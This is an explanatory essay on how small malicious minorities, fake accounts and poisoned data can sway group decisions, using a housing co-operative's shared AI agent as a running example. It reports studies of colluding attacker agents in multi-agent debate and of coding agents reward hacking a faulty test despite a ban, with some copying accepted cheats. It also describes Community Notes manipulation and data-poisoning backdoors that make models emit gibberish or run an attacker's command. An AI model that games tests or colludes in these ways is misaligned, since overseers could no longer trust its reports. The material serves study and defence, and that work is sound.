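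Suppose each malicious member wins over r others before the vote. The malicious side then has f(1 + r) votes, and it loses only if that is less than half of n. The limit of one half becomes

f/n < 1 / (2(1 + r)).

| Members each attacker wins over (r) | Malicious fraction must be below | Malicious members that 31 can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15 |
| 1 | 25% | 7 |
| 2 | 17% | 5 |
| 4 | 10% | 3 |
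| 9 | 5% | 1 |

This formula is only an illustration. It assumes that all the other members agree, that every attacker is equally persuasive, and that converts don't recruit others, though they may well do so. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that language-model agents pick up from one another in ordinary conversation and then pass on. If every supporter of a view won over one new member a day, a single malicious member's view would have sixteen supporters after four days, a majority of the co-operative. But growth would slow as honest members argued back and the people who are easy to convince ran out.

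So r depends on how much support the minority already has. Above a certain size, which researchers call the critical mass, the minority's support may grow by itself.

### The naming game

Most measurements of critical mass come from the naming game. The game pairs up members of a group at random, and the two members of each pair name the same object without conferring. Both gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Everyone then gets a new partner. Nobody sees what the whole group is doing, but the group usually settles on one name. Researchers then add a committed minority who always use the same alternative name.

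A committed minority can turn a group because each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. Suppose ordinary members use whichever name they heard more often from their last twelve partners, and toss a coin to break ties. If 20% of a large group is committed to a new name, only about 1.6% of the others use it at any moment, and they soon switch back. If 25% is committed, enough others switch and repeat the new name to their own partners that nearly everybody eventually adopts it.

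In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority could turn a group, using 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Participants earned money when their names matched and lost some when they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to promote a different one.

In five groups, confederates made up 21% or less, and on average 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

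In the co-operative, a quarter is eight members, about half the number that a majority vote can withstand. But ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere. In their model, for example, a smaller minority is enough when people have shorter memories.

### From 2% to 67%

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran the game with groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. In groups of Llama 3.1 agents, one established name collapsed without any committed agents.

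The range is so wide because a group of agents can strongly prefer one name even when a single agent doesn't. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose about equally between the letters Q and M. But after two particular failed rounds, an agent chose M 85% of the time, and with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal the group's preference, because differences like this add up over many rounds until M is much harder to displace than Q.

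In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the responses of four open-weight models to calculate the critical mass for every pair of words in several sets. In large groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. A group therefore has no single threshold, even if its members and rules stay the same.

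Attackers can sometimes turn a group with a smaller minority by promoting a third word first. In one example with Qwen agents, moving the group directly to the attackers' word took a committed minority of 17%. A minority of 14% could do it by promoting a third word just long enough to unsettle the old one, then switching to their target word. If they promoted the third word for too long, the group adopted that one instead.

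Fewer than one in ten routes through an intermediate word needed a smaller total number of committed agents than the direct route. But an attacker needs only one such route, and a designer who tested only direct challenges would miss it.

### Where the committed members are

In these experiments, anyone could meet anyone. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead put 10,000 simulated agents on networks, with behaviour copied from four language models. On the most uneven network, about half of the agents had only four or five contacts, while a few had up to 100. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

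These three figures are closer than they look. An agent with 50 contacts takes part in ten times as many conversations as one with five. Based on the numbers of contacts that Passaro and colleagues report, the best-connected 3% and the least-connected 35% each have about 16% of all the connections in the network. The number of committed agents apparently mattered only through its effect on their share of the conversations.

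*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly warns that a minority can increase its effective size by producing more content than everyone else. In the co-operative, three members who write half of the messages about the roof may have far more influence than their three votes would give them. If the shared agent runs the discussion, it can reduce this advantage by giving each member one statement of limited length and showing the statements in random order.

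Restricting who talks to whom is a less reliable defence. When each agent had four fixed contacts instead of being able to meet everyone, the median critical mass for displacing the more popular word fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 agents but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama agents.

### When there is a right answer

A name in the naming game is neither right nor wrong, and players gain only by matching their partners. Once enough partners use the new name, a player who keeps the old one loses points, even if they prefer it. Residents gain nothing by agreeing with their neighbours in a private vote about the roof. The thresholds therefore apply best to habits, such as which chat the residents use to report leaks, or what their agents treat as urgent.

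To change a factual answer, an attacker has to change what members believe, and language models seem fairly resistant to this. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended a debate with the option they started with in 92% to 97% of cases. When another agent was told to oppose them, they sounded less sure but rarely changed their answer.

In the MADBench debates, where up to three of five agents were malicious, Liu and colleagues found that at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. For groups of that size, r is therefore at most about 0.13. The colluders changed a much larger share of the final answers, mainly because the model that chose the final answer was shown three agents agreeing.

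An attacker may only need to make honest agents doubt the right answer, without converting them to the wrong one. In one of the debates, two honest agents correctly answered "Avatar" while three colluders insisted on "Endgame". By the end, one honest agent called the question inconclusive, the other called it ambiguous, and the group's final answer was "Endgame".

Attackers seem to be more convincing when they agree with each other. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put two attackers in groups of five agents that solved maths, coding and general-knowledge problems. The attackers either spread misinformation separately or praised each other's answers and questioned anyone who disagreed.

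| Model | Groups misled by separate attackers | Groups misled by coordinated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 53.6% |

Two out of five is a minority, so a majority vote would have withstood both attacks if the honest agents had all known the answer. The two kinds of attacker also followed different scripts, so the wording may account for some of the difference in their results. MADBench provides some evidence of this. In it, a single attacker changed 14.8% of answers with the instructions meant for colluders and 7.5% with those meant for independent attackers. Coordination can't explain that gap, because a lone attacker has nobody to collude with.

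Tao and colleagues also built a defence, which identified attackers with up to 88% accuracy. One model monitors the discussion for clusters of agents who support each other and attack outsiders. It then asks the suspects trap questions, and the system cuts off those whose answers expose them. In the co-operative, the three wheelchair users who want a reliable lift might also support each other and criticise everyone else's budget, so the defence would rely heavily on the trap questions to distinguish them from attackers.

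### Borderline decisions

Many group decisions are neither arbitrary nor easy to check. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested groups of twelve Llama-3.1-8B agents on one such decision: whether to dismiss a security alert or escalate it to a human. The evidence for one alert was deliberately borderline. Committed attackers always argued for dismissal.

The other agents' average probability of dismissing the alert was 61% with two attackers, 66% with four, and 68% with five. This average rose gradually, with no sudden tipping point.

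A clear rule protected the agents better. When the instructions banned dismissing an alert with a missing audit record, an agent working alone almost always followed the ban. Even when six of the twelve agents were attackers arguing for dismissal, the other six dismissed the alert only about four percentage points more often than the researchers had forecast from the number of attackers alone.

The experiment still told agents they would gain points for matching their partner, so it probably overstates the pressure to conform in a private vote. The model is also small. Magistrali and Shani tried other small models, but those models' answers varied too little across the alerts to show whether the results carry over.

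Letting agents read the honest agents' reasons had mixed effects. On one alert, three attackers gave a persuasive argument with every dismissal. The other agents' dismissals rose by 21 percentage points when the honest agents' reasons were hidden and fell by two points when they were visible. But on the borderline alert, the honest agents' reasons made the group more willing to dismiss even without attackers. With six attackers, groups that shared real reasons reached a lasting majority for dismissal sooner than groups that saw random words instead.

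The effect of an attack can also depend on how long it lasts. In one set of runs with six attackers, no group reached a lasting majority for dismissal within twenty rounds, but some groups given sixty rounds did. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) ran a simple simulation in which committed members moved around a network and everyone else copied the majority of their neighbours. In many settings the minority always won if it had enough time. Real people don't copy their neighbours so mechanically, but a threshold measured in a short experiment may be too high for an argument that goes on for months. The co-operative can limit this risk by setting a closing date for the discussion.

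A group may recover once the attackers are gone. When Magistrali and Shani replaced the attackers with honest agents, the group's average behaviour moved back towards its earlier level, even after thirty rounds of pressure. However, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports that on some pairs of opinions, a minority of fewer than 10% of agents could change the opinion of a group of 50 or more, and the group kept the new opinion after the minority left.

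### Cheating that spreads by example

A much smaller minority can be enough if it shows others a shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions banned cheating to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

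When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. The record still contained working code that passed the faulty test.

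Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. In networks where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the agents that weren't planted who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

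About 57 of the 191 agents who were free to choose (30%) cheated, but the one cheater among the 256 agents probably won over fewer than that, because some agents cheat without an example to copy. In a separate test, 14% cheated after seeing only six teammates fail honestly. On a second problem in the same networks, nobody cheated.

Persuasion by the cheater had little effect. When the cheater also recommended the method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18, but it had to come before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

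Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All the tasks were programming problems, but something similar could happen in a co-operative whose members use personal agents. Suppose one agent gets a repair paid for without the required second quote, and the shared log marks the payment as approved. Other agents that read the log may treat the rule as optional. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The shared agent could similarly check for both quotes before it writes "approved". Reversing a mistaken approval later helps less. In Vaid's tests, a line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from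 96% to 68%.

### Voting before the discussion

If members vote before they discuss the question, nobody can use the discussion to change those votes. Suppose ten of the 31 members are malicious and all 21 honest members want the roof repaired. A vote before the discussion passes the repair by 21 to 10. If the malicious members then persuade six honest members to oppose it, a vote after the discussion rejects it by 16 to 15.

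A record of independent answers also makes errors easier to correct. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of models judged proposed solutions, and the researchers replaced one judge's vote with the result of an automatic check. Replacing the vote before any debate changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases, always for the better. Replacing it after one round of debate changed no decisions, because the judges no longer disagreed enough for one vote to matter. Even before debate, the effect was tiny, and all eight cases involved the same two solutions.

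*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) proposes a method, Private Anchor, meant to preserve independence during the discussion as well. Each agent also gives a private reply, separate from what it tells the others. This takes four or five model calls per agent in each round after the first.

Skipping discussion would also protect members from persuasion, but they would lose information that should change their votes, such as Ann's discovery that the cheapest roofing quote leaves out the scaffolding. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and when they disagreed at first, the debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it overturned right ones. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) finds that whether discussion beats a simple vote depends on whether members voice disagreement. If they do, a group can reach the right answer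 even when its majority starts out wrong.

If a second vote after the discussion gives a different result, the agent can ask the members who switched why they did, and check any factual claims they mention before acting on the new result.

The first vote protects members only from influence that comes after it. A malicious member who knows the question is coming can lobby the neighbours a week earlier. The agent can make this harder by sending out the ballot when it announces the question, but it can't do much about an argument over the roof that has been going on for years.

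## Is a fraction the right measure when accounts are cheap and each decision draws few votes?

An attacker who can't persuade other members can try creating fake ones. All the limits so far are based on the number of members, so they apply only if the agent knows how many people it serves. If the co-operative lets anyone with an email address vote, one saboteur among 31 members can open 31 accounts and outvote the other 30, controlling 51% of the accounts despite being only 3% of the people.

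This is a Sybil attack, in which one person takes part under many identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied it in networks where computers store files for strangers. Such networks keep several copies of each file in case some of the strangers are dishonest, but the copies are no protection if one person holds all of them. A limit of one third or one half means little here, because the attacker chooses the malicious fraction. Capping each account's influence doesn't help either, since an attacker with a hundred accounts gets a hundred times the cap.

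If every malicious member runs g accounts and every honest member runs one, a majority vote among n people withstands f malicious ones only if

f/n < 1 / (1 + g).

The co-operative can withstand fifteen malicious members with one account each, ten with two each, or two with ten each, but not even one with thirty. Douceur's rule is simpler and slightly more cautious. If a system tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities and each bad participant can present g identities, it tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad participants.

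### Checking that members are real

One remedy is to require a fee or the solution to a computational puzzle for each account. The poorest honest member must be able to meet this requirement, so an attacker with a hundred times that member's resources can still run a hundred accounts. Douceur also shows that the agent must test everybody at the same time, because otherwise one person can pass the test repeatedly under different names. The co-operative could safely count members at a general meeting, where nobody can be in two seats at once, but not by phoning them one after another.

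Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs two members to vouch for them, two malicious members can admit as many imaginary residents as they like. To guard against ten malicious members, the co-operative would have to require eleven members to vouch for each newcomer, and a new resident who knows only the couple downstairs couldn't join. Even one malicious person can exploit vouching if members check newcomers at different times. With thirty honest members and two needed to vouch for each newcomer, that person could get fifteen accounts by giving each pair of members a different name.

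Douceur concludes that, in a large network, only a trusted authority that gives each participant one identity can rule out Sybil attacks. The co-operative's register of flats already serves as that authority, but larger groups find this harder. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that somebody usually has to check people by hand or in person, and that the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. The co-operative, for example, must cancel the account of a resident who moved out in March.

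Some systems rely on an authority that someone else runs. A service that asks for a phone number, for example, relies on phone companies to make extra numbers hard to get. Douceur warns that a change in the other party's system can remove this protection without the service's operators noticing.

Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different living person, ideally without revealing who that person is. Some schemes scan people's irises, and others require everyone to attend a gathering at the same hour. A fraction of accounts then roughly corresponds to a fraction of people again. But people can sell or lend their credentials, and a check at enrolment doesn't show who or what operates the account afterwards.

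### How Community Notes chooses what to publish

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is a good test of these ideas because its contributors are strangers who choose what to vote on. They write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X aims to publish a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. It also releases its code and ratings, so outsiders can test the system.

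The core algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

- μ is a baseline for all ratings, about 0.17.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's quality.
- fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political leaning. Their product is positive if the two viewpoints match and negative if they clash.

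The software estimates the values that best fit all the ratings. A note qualifies for publication if its quality score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some other checks.

The fitting procedure also penalises large values. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains that the penalty is five times as strong for quality as for viewpoint, so the model tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint where possible. He calculates that the penalty has the same effect on a note's quality score as about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness.

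For example, suppose that everybody who rates a note calls it helpful, and that each rater has a leniency of 0.17. Subtracting the baseline and the leniency from a rating of 1 leaves 0.66 for the model to explain. If all the raters have a viewpoint of 0.5, the quality score never rises above about 0.29, even with a million of them. If half are at 0.5 and half at −0.5, a shared viewpoint can't explain their agreement, and fourteen ratings are enough to reach 0.40. (This treats the raters' own values as fixed and leaves out the further checks.)

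Casting many votes from one political camp therefore doesn't work, which is an advantage over a majority vote. But few people decide each note. More than 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, while the median published note in Laprevotte's more recent data had 57 ratings. X publishes only about 9% of notes, and many of the others stop getting ratings. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every core check except the quality threshold. A third of them would eventually have qualified if they had kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

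### What a minority of bad raters can do

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the algorithm on simulated notes because nobody knows the true quality of real ones. The simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as real ratings. Bad raters rated unhelpful notes normally but marked down any note good enough to publish.

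When about 12% of raters always did this, the system published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters didn't have to coordinate to cause this. If they misbehaved only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

Twelve per cent is far below one half, partly because publication requires much more than a majority. With the average values in the earlier example, a note at the threshold has an average rating of about 0.74. If 12% of its raters give it 0, the other ratings must average at least 0.84 for the note to reach the threshold.

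The other reason is a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the system's final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter removed most of the bad raters when there were few of them. Once they reached about 12%, they changed so many decisions that their ratings began to look accurate, and the filter stopped removing them.

In another set of simulations, bad raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular political leaning. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of those notes and left the other side's notes untouched. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side. A platform might notice such a campaign, because the share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to 1%.

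The algorithm also made many mistakes when there were no bad raters. Truong and colleagues say in one passage that it failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes, and in another that it failed to publish more than 40%. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The tests differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that many of these mistakes come from having few ratings per note.

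These simulations assigned raters to notes largely at random, so if 12% of raters were bad, about 12% of the ratings on a typical note were bad too. Real attackers can all rate the same note.

### Fewer than ten ratings

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many coordinated ratings it would take to lift real notes over the 0.40 threshold. It used notes less than two weeks old in January 2025, because X locks a note's status after two weeks. Up to 10.7% of notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median quality score needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

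That figure assumes the attacker's accounts can appear anywhere on the scale of viewpoints. It was 7.0% with the narrower range that simulated accounts had reached. It was between 27% and 32% among all notes below the publication threshold, including some that may have deserved to pass. But the attacker could not push any of the notes that raters had clearly rejected, with scores below −0.05, above the threshold this way.

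The algorithm is vulnerable because it infers people's viewpoints from their ratings of other notes. One person's accounts can therefore appear to belong to people who disagree, and when they all support the same note, the algorithm wrongly treats their support as a consensus. Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's quality score, and Laprevotte describes how a supportive rating can lower it. So the number of malicious ratings on a note doesn't fully determine their effect.

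Nine accounts are less than 0.001% of the 1.15 million people who have rated notes, but they are 16% of the raters on a note with 57 ratings. On a note with ten honest ratings, they would be nearly half. A claim that Community Notes tolerates some percentage of malicious raters therefore means very little unless it refers to the raters of a particular note.

### X's reply, and what it leaves open

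Selvam and colleagues studied only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards. It looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds notes back for a while to collect more ratings. A published note attracts further ratings, which may lead X to remove it. Another safeguard requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this would do little against accounts that already imitate both sides.

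The researchers also designed a fix, which X has deployed. X asks some contributors to rate notes they didn't choose. The fix recalculates a note's score from these requested ratings alone, and blocks publication if the new score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. If X asked a random 1% of accounts, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of lifting one note from about $30 to about $3,000.

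Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the team. They know the system well but also have an interest in showing that it is safe. The hundredfold increase comes from their cost model, so it doesn't show how attacks changed after X deployed the fix.

The fix also addresses only unwanted publication. Laprevotte, using data up to August 2026, reports that a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current rule. Promoting notes was much harder, and five accounts succeeded with only 4.0% of their targets.

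Laprevotte proposes publishing more notes by precedent. A note would qualify if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X had already published, and if it would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. Adding this rule to X's own would cut the lone suppressor's success rate to 5.6% but raise the five promoters' rate to 17.7%. The co-operative faces the same trade-off when it sets the number of votes needed to hire a contractor.

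### What changes when AI runs the accounts

X requires each contributor to verify a phone number, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs about $3 a month. They put the cost of a rating at five cents, assuming that a person spends ten seconds on it and earns California's minimum wage. Ten accounts therefore cost about $30 for a month, and ten ratings cost about 50 cents. An AI agent could do the rating for almost nothing, but in an attack on a single note, that would save only the 50 cents.

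AI matters much more to an attacker who wants to keep many accounts active for months. Rating ten notes a day from each of a thousand accounts would take nearly 28 hours of work a day. At five cents a rating, the labour would cost $15,000 a month, five times as much as the phone numbers. Automation would remove most of that expense and could also give each account more varied habits, which would make it harder to spot accounts that act together.

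Legitimate AI contributors can strain the system as well. Since July 2025, X has let people use AI to write notes, although humans still rate them. Contributors created about 857,000 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, compared with about 1.87 million in all the years up to June 2025. If ratings don't increase as fast as notes, each note will get fewer ratings, and an attacker will need fewer accounts to change a note's result. Truong and colleagues also warn that AI writing tools may make the system more vulnerable to coordination.

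Allowing only humans to rate is a sensible precaution, but requiring a phone number can't guarantee that a rater is human. The co-operative can avoid most of the problem by giving each flat one vote. A member who uses five personal agents to argue about the roof would still have only one vote.

### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

Another way to make fake accounts less useful is to make influence depend on past behaviour. The standard algorithm gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality score once it has adjusted for leniency and viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number for each rater, ρᵤ, so that the predicted rating becomes

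μ + iᵤ + ρᵤiₙ + fᵤfₙ.

A rater gets a high ρᵤ if their past ratings rose and fell with the estimated quality of the notes, after the effect of viewpoint is removed. A rater who always votes with one political side, or rates everything helpful, gets a low ρᵤ. Newcomers start near 1, the value the standard algorithm effectively gives everyone. In data from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the lowest-scoring 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence.

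The researchers added coordinated attacks to these data. A hundred groups, each with 10 to 80 accounts, gave the lowest rating to good notes from the opposing side. Under the new method, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less, measured by squared distance, than under the standard algorithm. The new method also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, although accuracy here meant how close each method came to its own later estimate.

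This reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can rate honestly for months to build a good record, then use it to sway a few important notes. A large enough group can also shift the quality estimates that determine everyone's record, much as bad raters defeated the filter in Truong and colleagues' simulations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that newcomers could instead start with no influence and earn it. That would weaken an attack by new accounts, but honest newcomers would have to wait, and notes would take longer to reach a decision.

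### Letting chance choose the voters

Letting members choose what to vote on gives attackers an advantage. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and a typical item attracts 57 honest votes. Then 58 malicious members, or 0.6% of the membership, can outvote the honest voters on any typical item they choose. The remaining 942 are enough to do the same to sixteen other items.

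Now suppose the agent picks fifteen members at random for each item and counts only their votes. The malicious members can no longer gather where they are needed, and they win a majority only if at least eight of them happen to land on the same panel. If a fraction p of a large membership is malicious, the chance of this is the sum of

C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

for k from 8 to 15, where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of fifteen. With 10% malicious members, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. With 30%, it is 5%.

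| Malicious share of members | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 | Panel of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% | under 0.0001% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% | under 0.0001% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 7% |

Each panel could have a malicious majority, so the chance that at least one does grows with the number of decisions. If 10% of members are malicious, a platform that makes 10,000 decisions has about a 29% chance of drawing at least one such panel. If honest panellists split three to one, five malicious members voting with the minority are enough to produce a tie on average, and each panel has a 1.3% chance of including at least five.

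Panels also work only if the people chosen reply. Suppose 10% of members are malicious and always reply, but only one in five honest members does. If the agent keeps inviting people until fifteen have voted, about 36% of those who reply will be malicious on average, and the chance of a malicious majority rises from 3 in 100,000 with full response to about one in eight. The agent should make voting quick, send reminders, and treat a low response rate as a warning. Random selection also doesn't protect against a forged report that misleads the honest panellists.

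The co-operative has little use for panels. If ten of its 31 members are malicious, a panel of fifteen has a malicious majority about 2% of the time, but a vote of all 31 never does. Panels make sense when a group has too many decisions for everyone to vote on each one.

They also don't replace identity checks, since an attacker can fill the membership with fake accounts before the draw. But the attacker has to outnumber people across the whole platform, not just on one item. To make up 10% of a pool that also contained 1.15 million honest raters, an attacker would need about 128,000 accounts, which at $3 each would cost about $385,000 a month. Even then, the attacker would rarely control a panel of fifteen.

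### When a fixed number is enough

The same problem arises when a model learns from many people's text. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Researchers used to describe these attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the percentage hardly mattered for a simple attack meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

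About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

A likely explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence about what should follow it. Among the documents that do contain it, the malicious share is 100%, as in a vote where only the attacker takes part.

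Clean data can even make poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another model had written while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists that didn't involve Michael, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned him. The ordinary lists apparently helped the model connect the odd behaviour with the name. The effect still disappeared below a minimum number of poisoned examples.

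The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack, though. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, it did so on only 1.4% of them. Each result comes from a single training run.

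A fraction is still a useful measure of general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that when part of a model's training data is corrupted, its predictions of ordinary text get worse roughly as a power law in the corrupted share. This makes sense because clean documents provide evidence about ordinary text, so they counteract the corrupted ones.

A shared agent that learns from its members' messages has the same weakness. If only one resident writes about the lift engineer, everything the agent learns about the engineer comes from that resident, even if those messages are 1% of the total. Before relying on a claim from only one member, the agent could ask a second member, preferably chosen at random, to confirm it.
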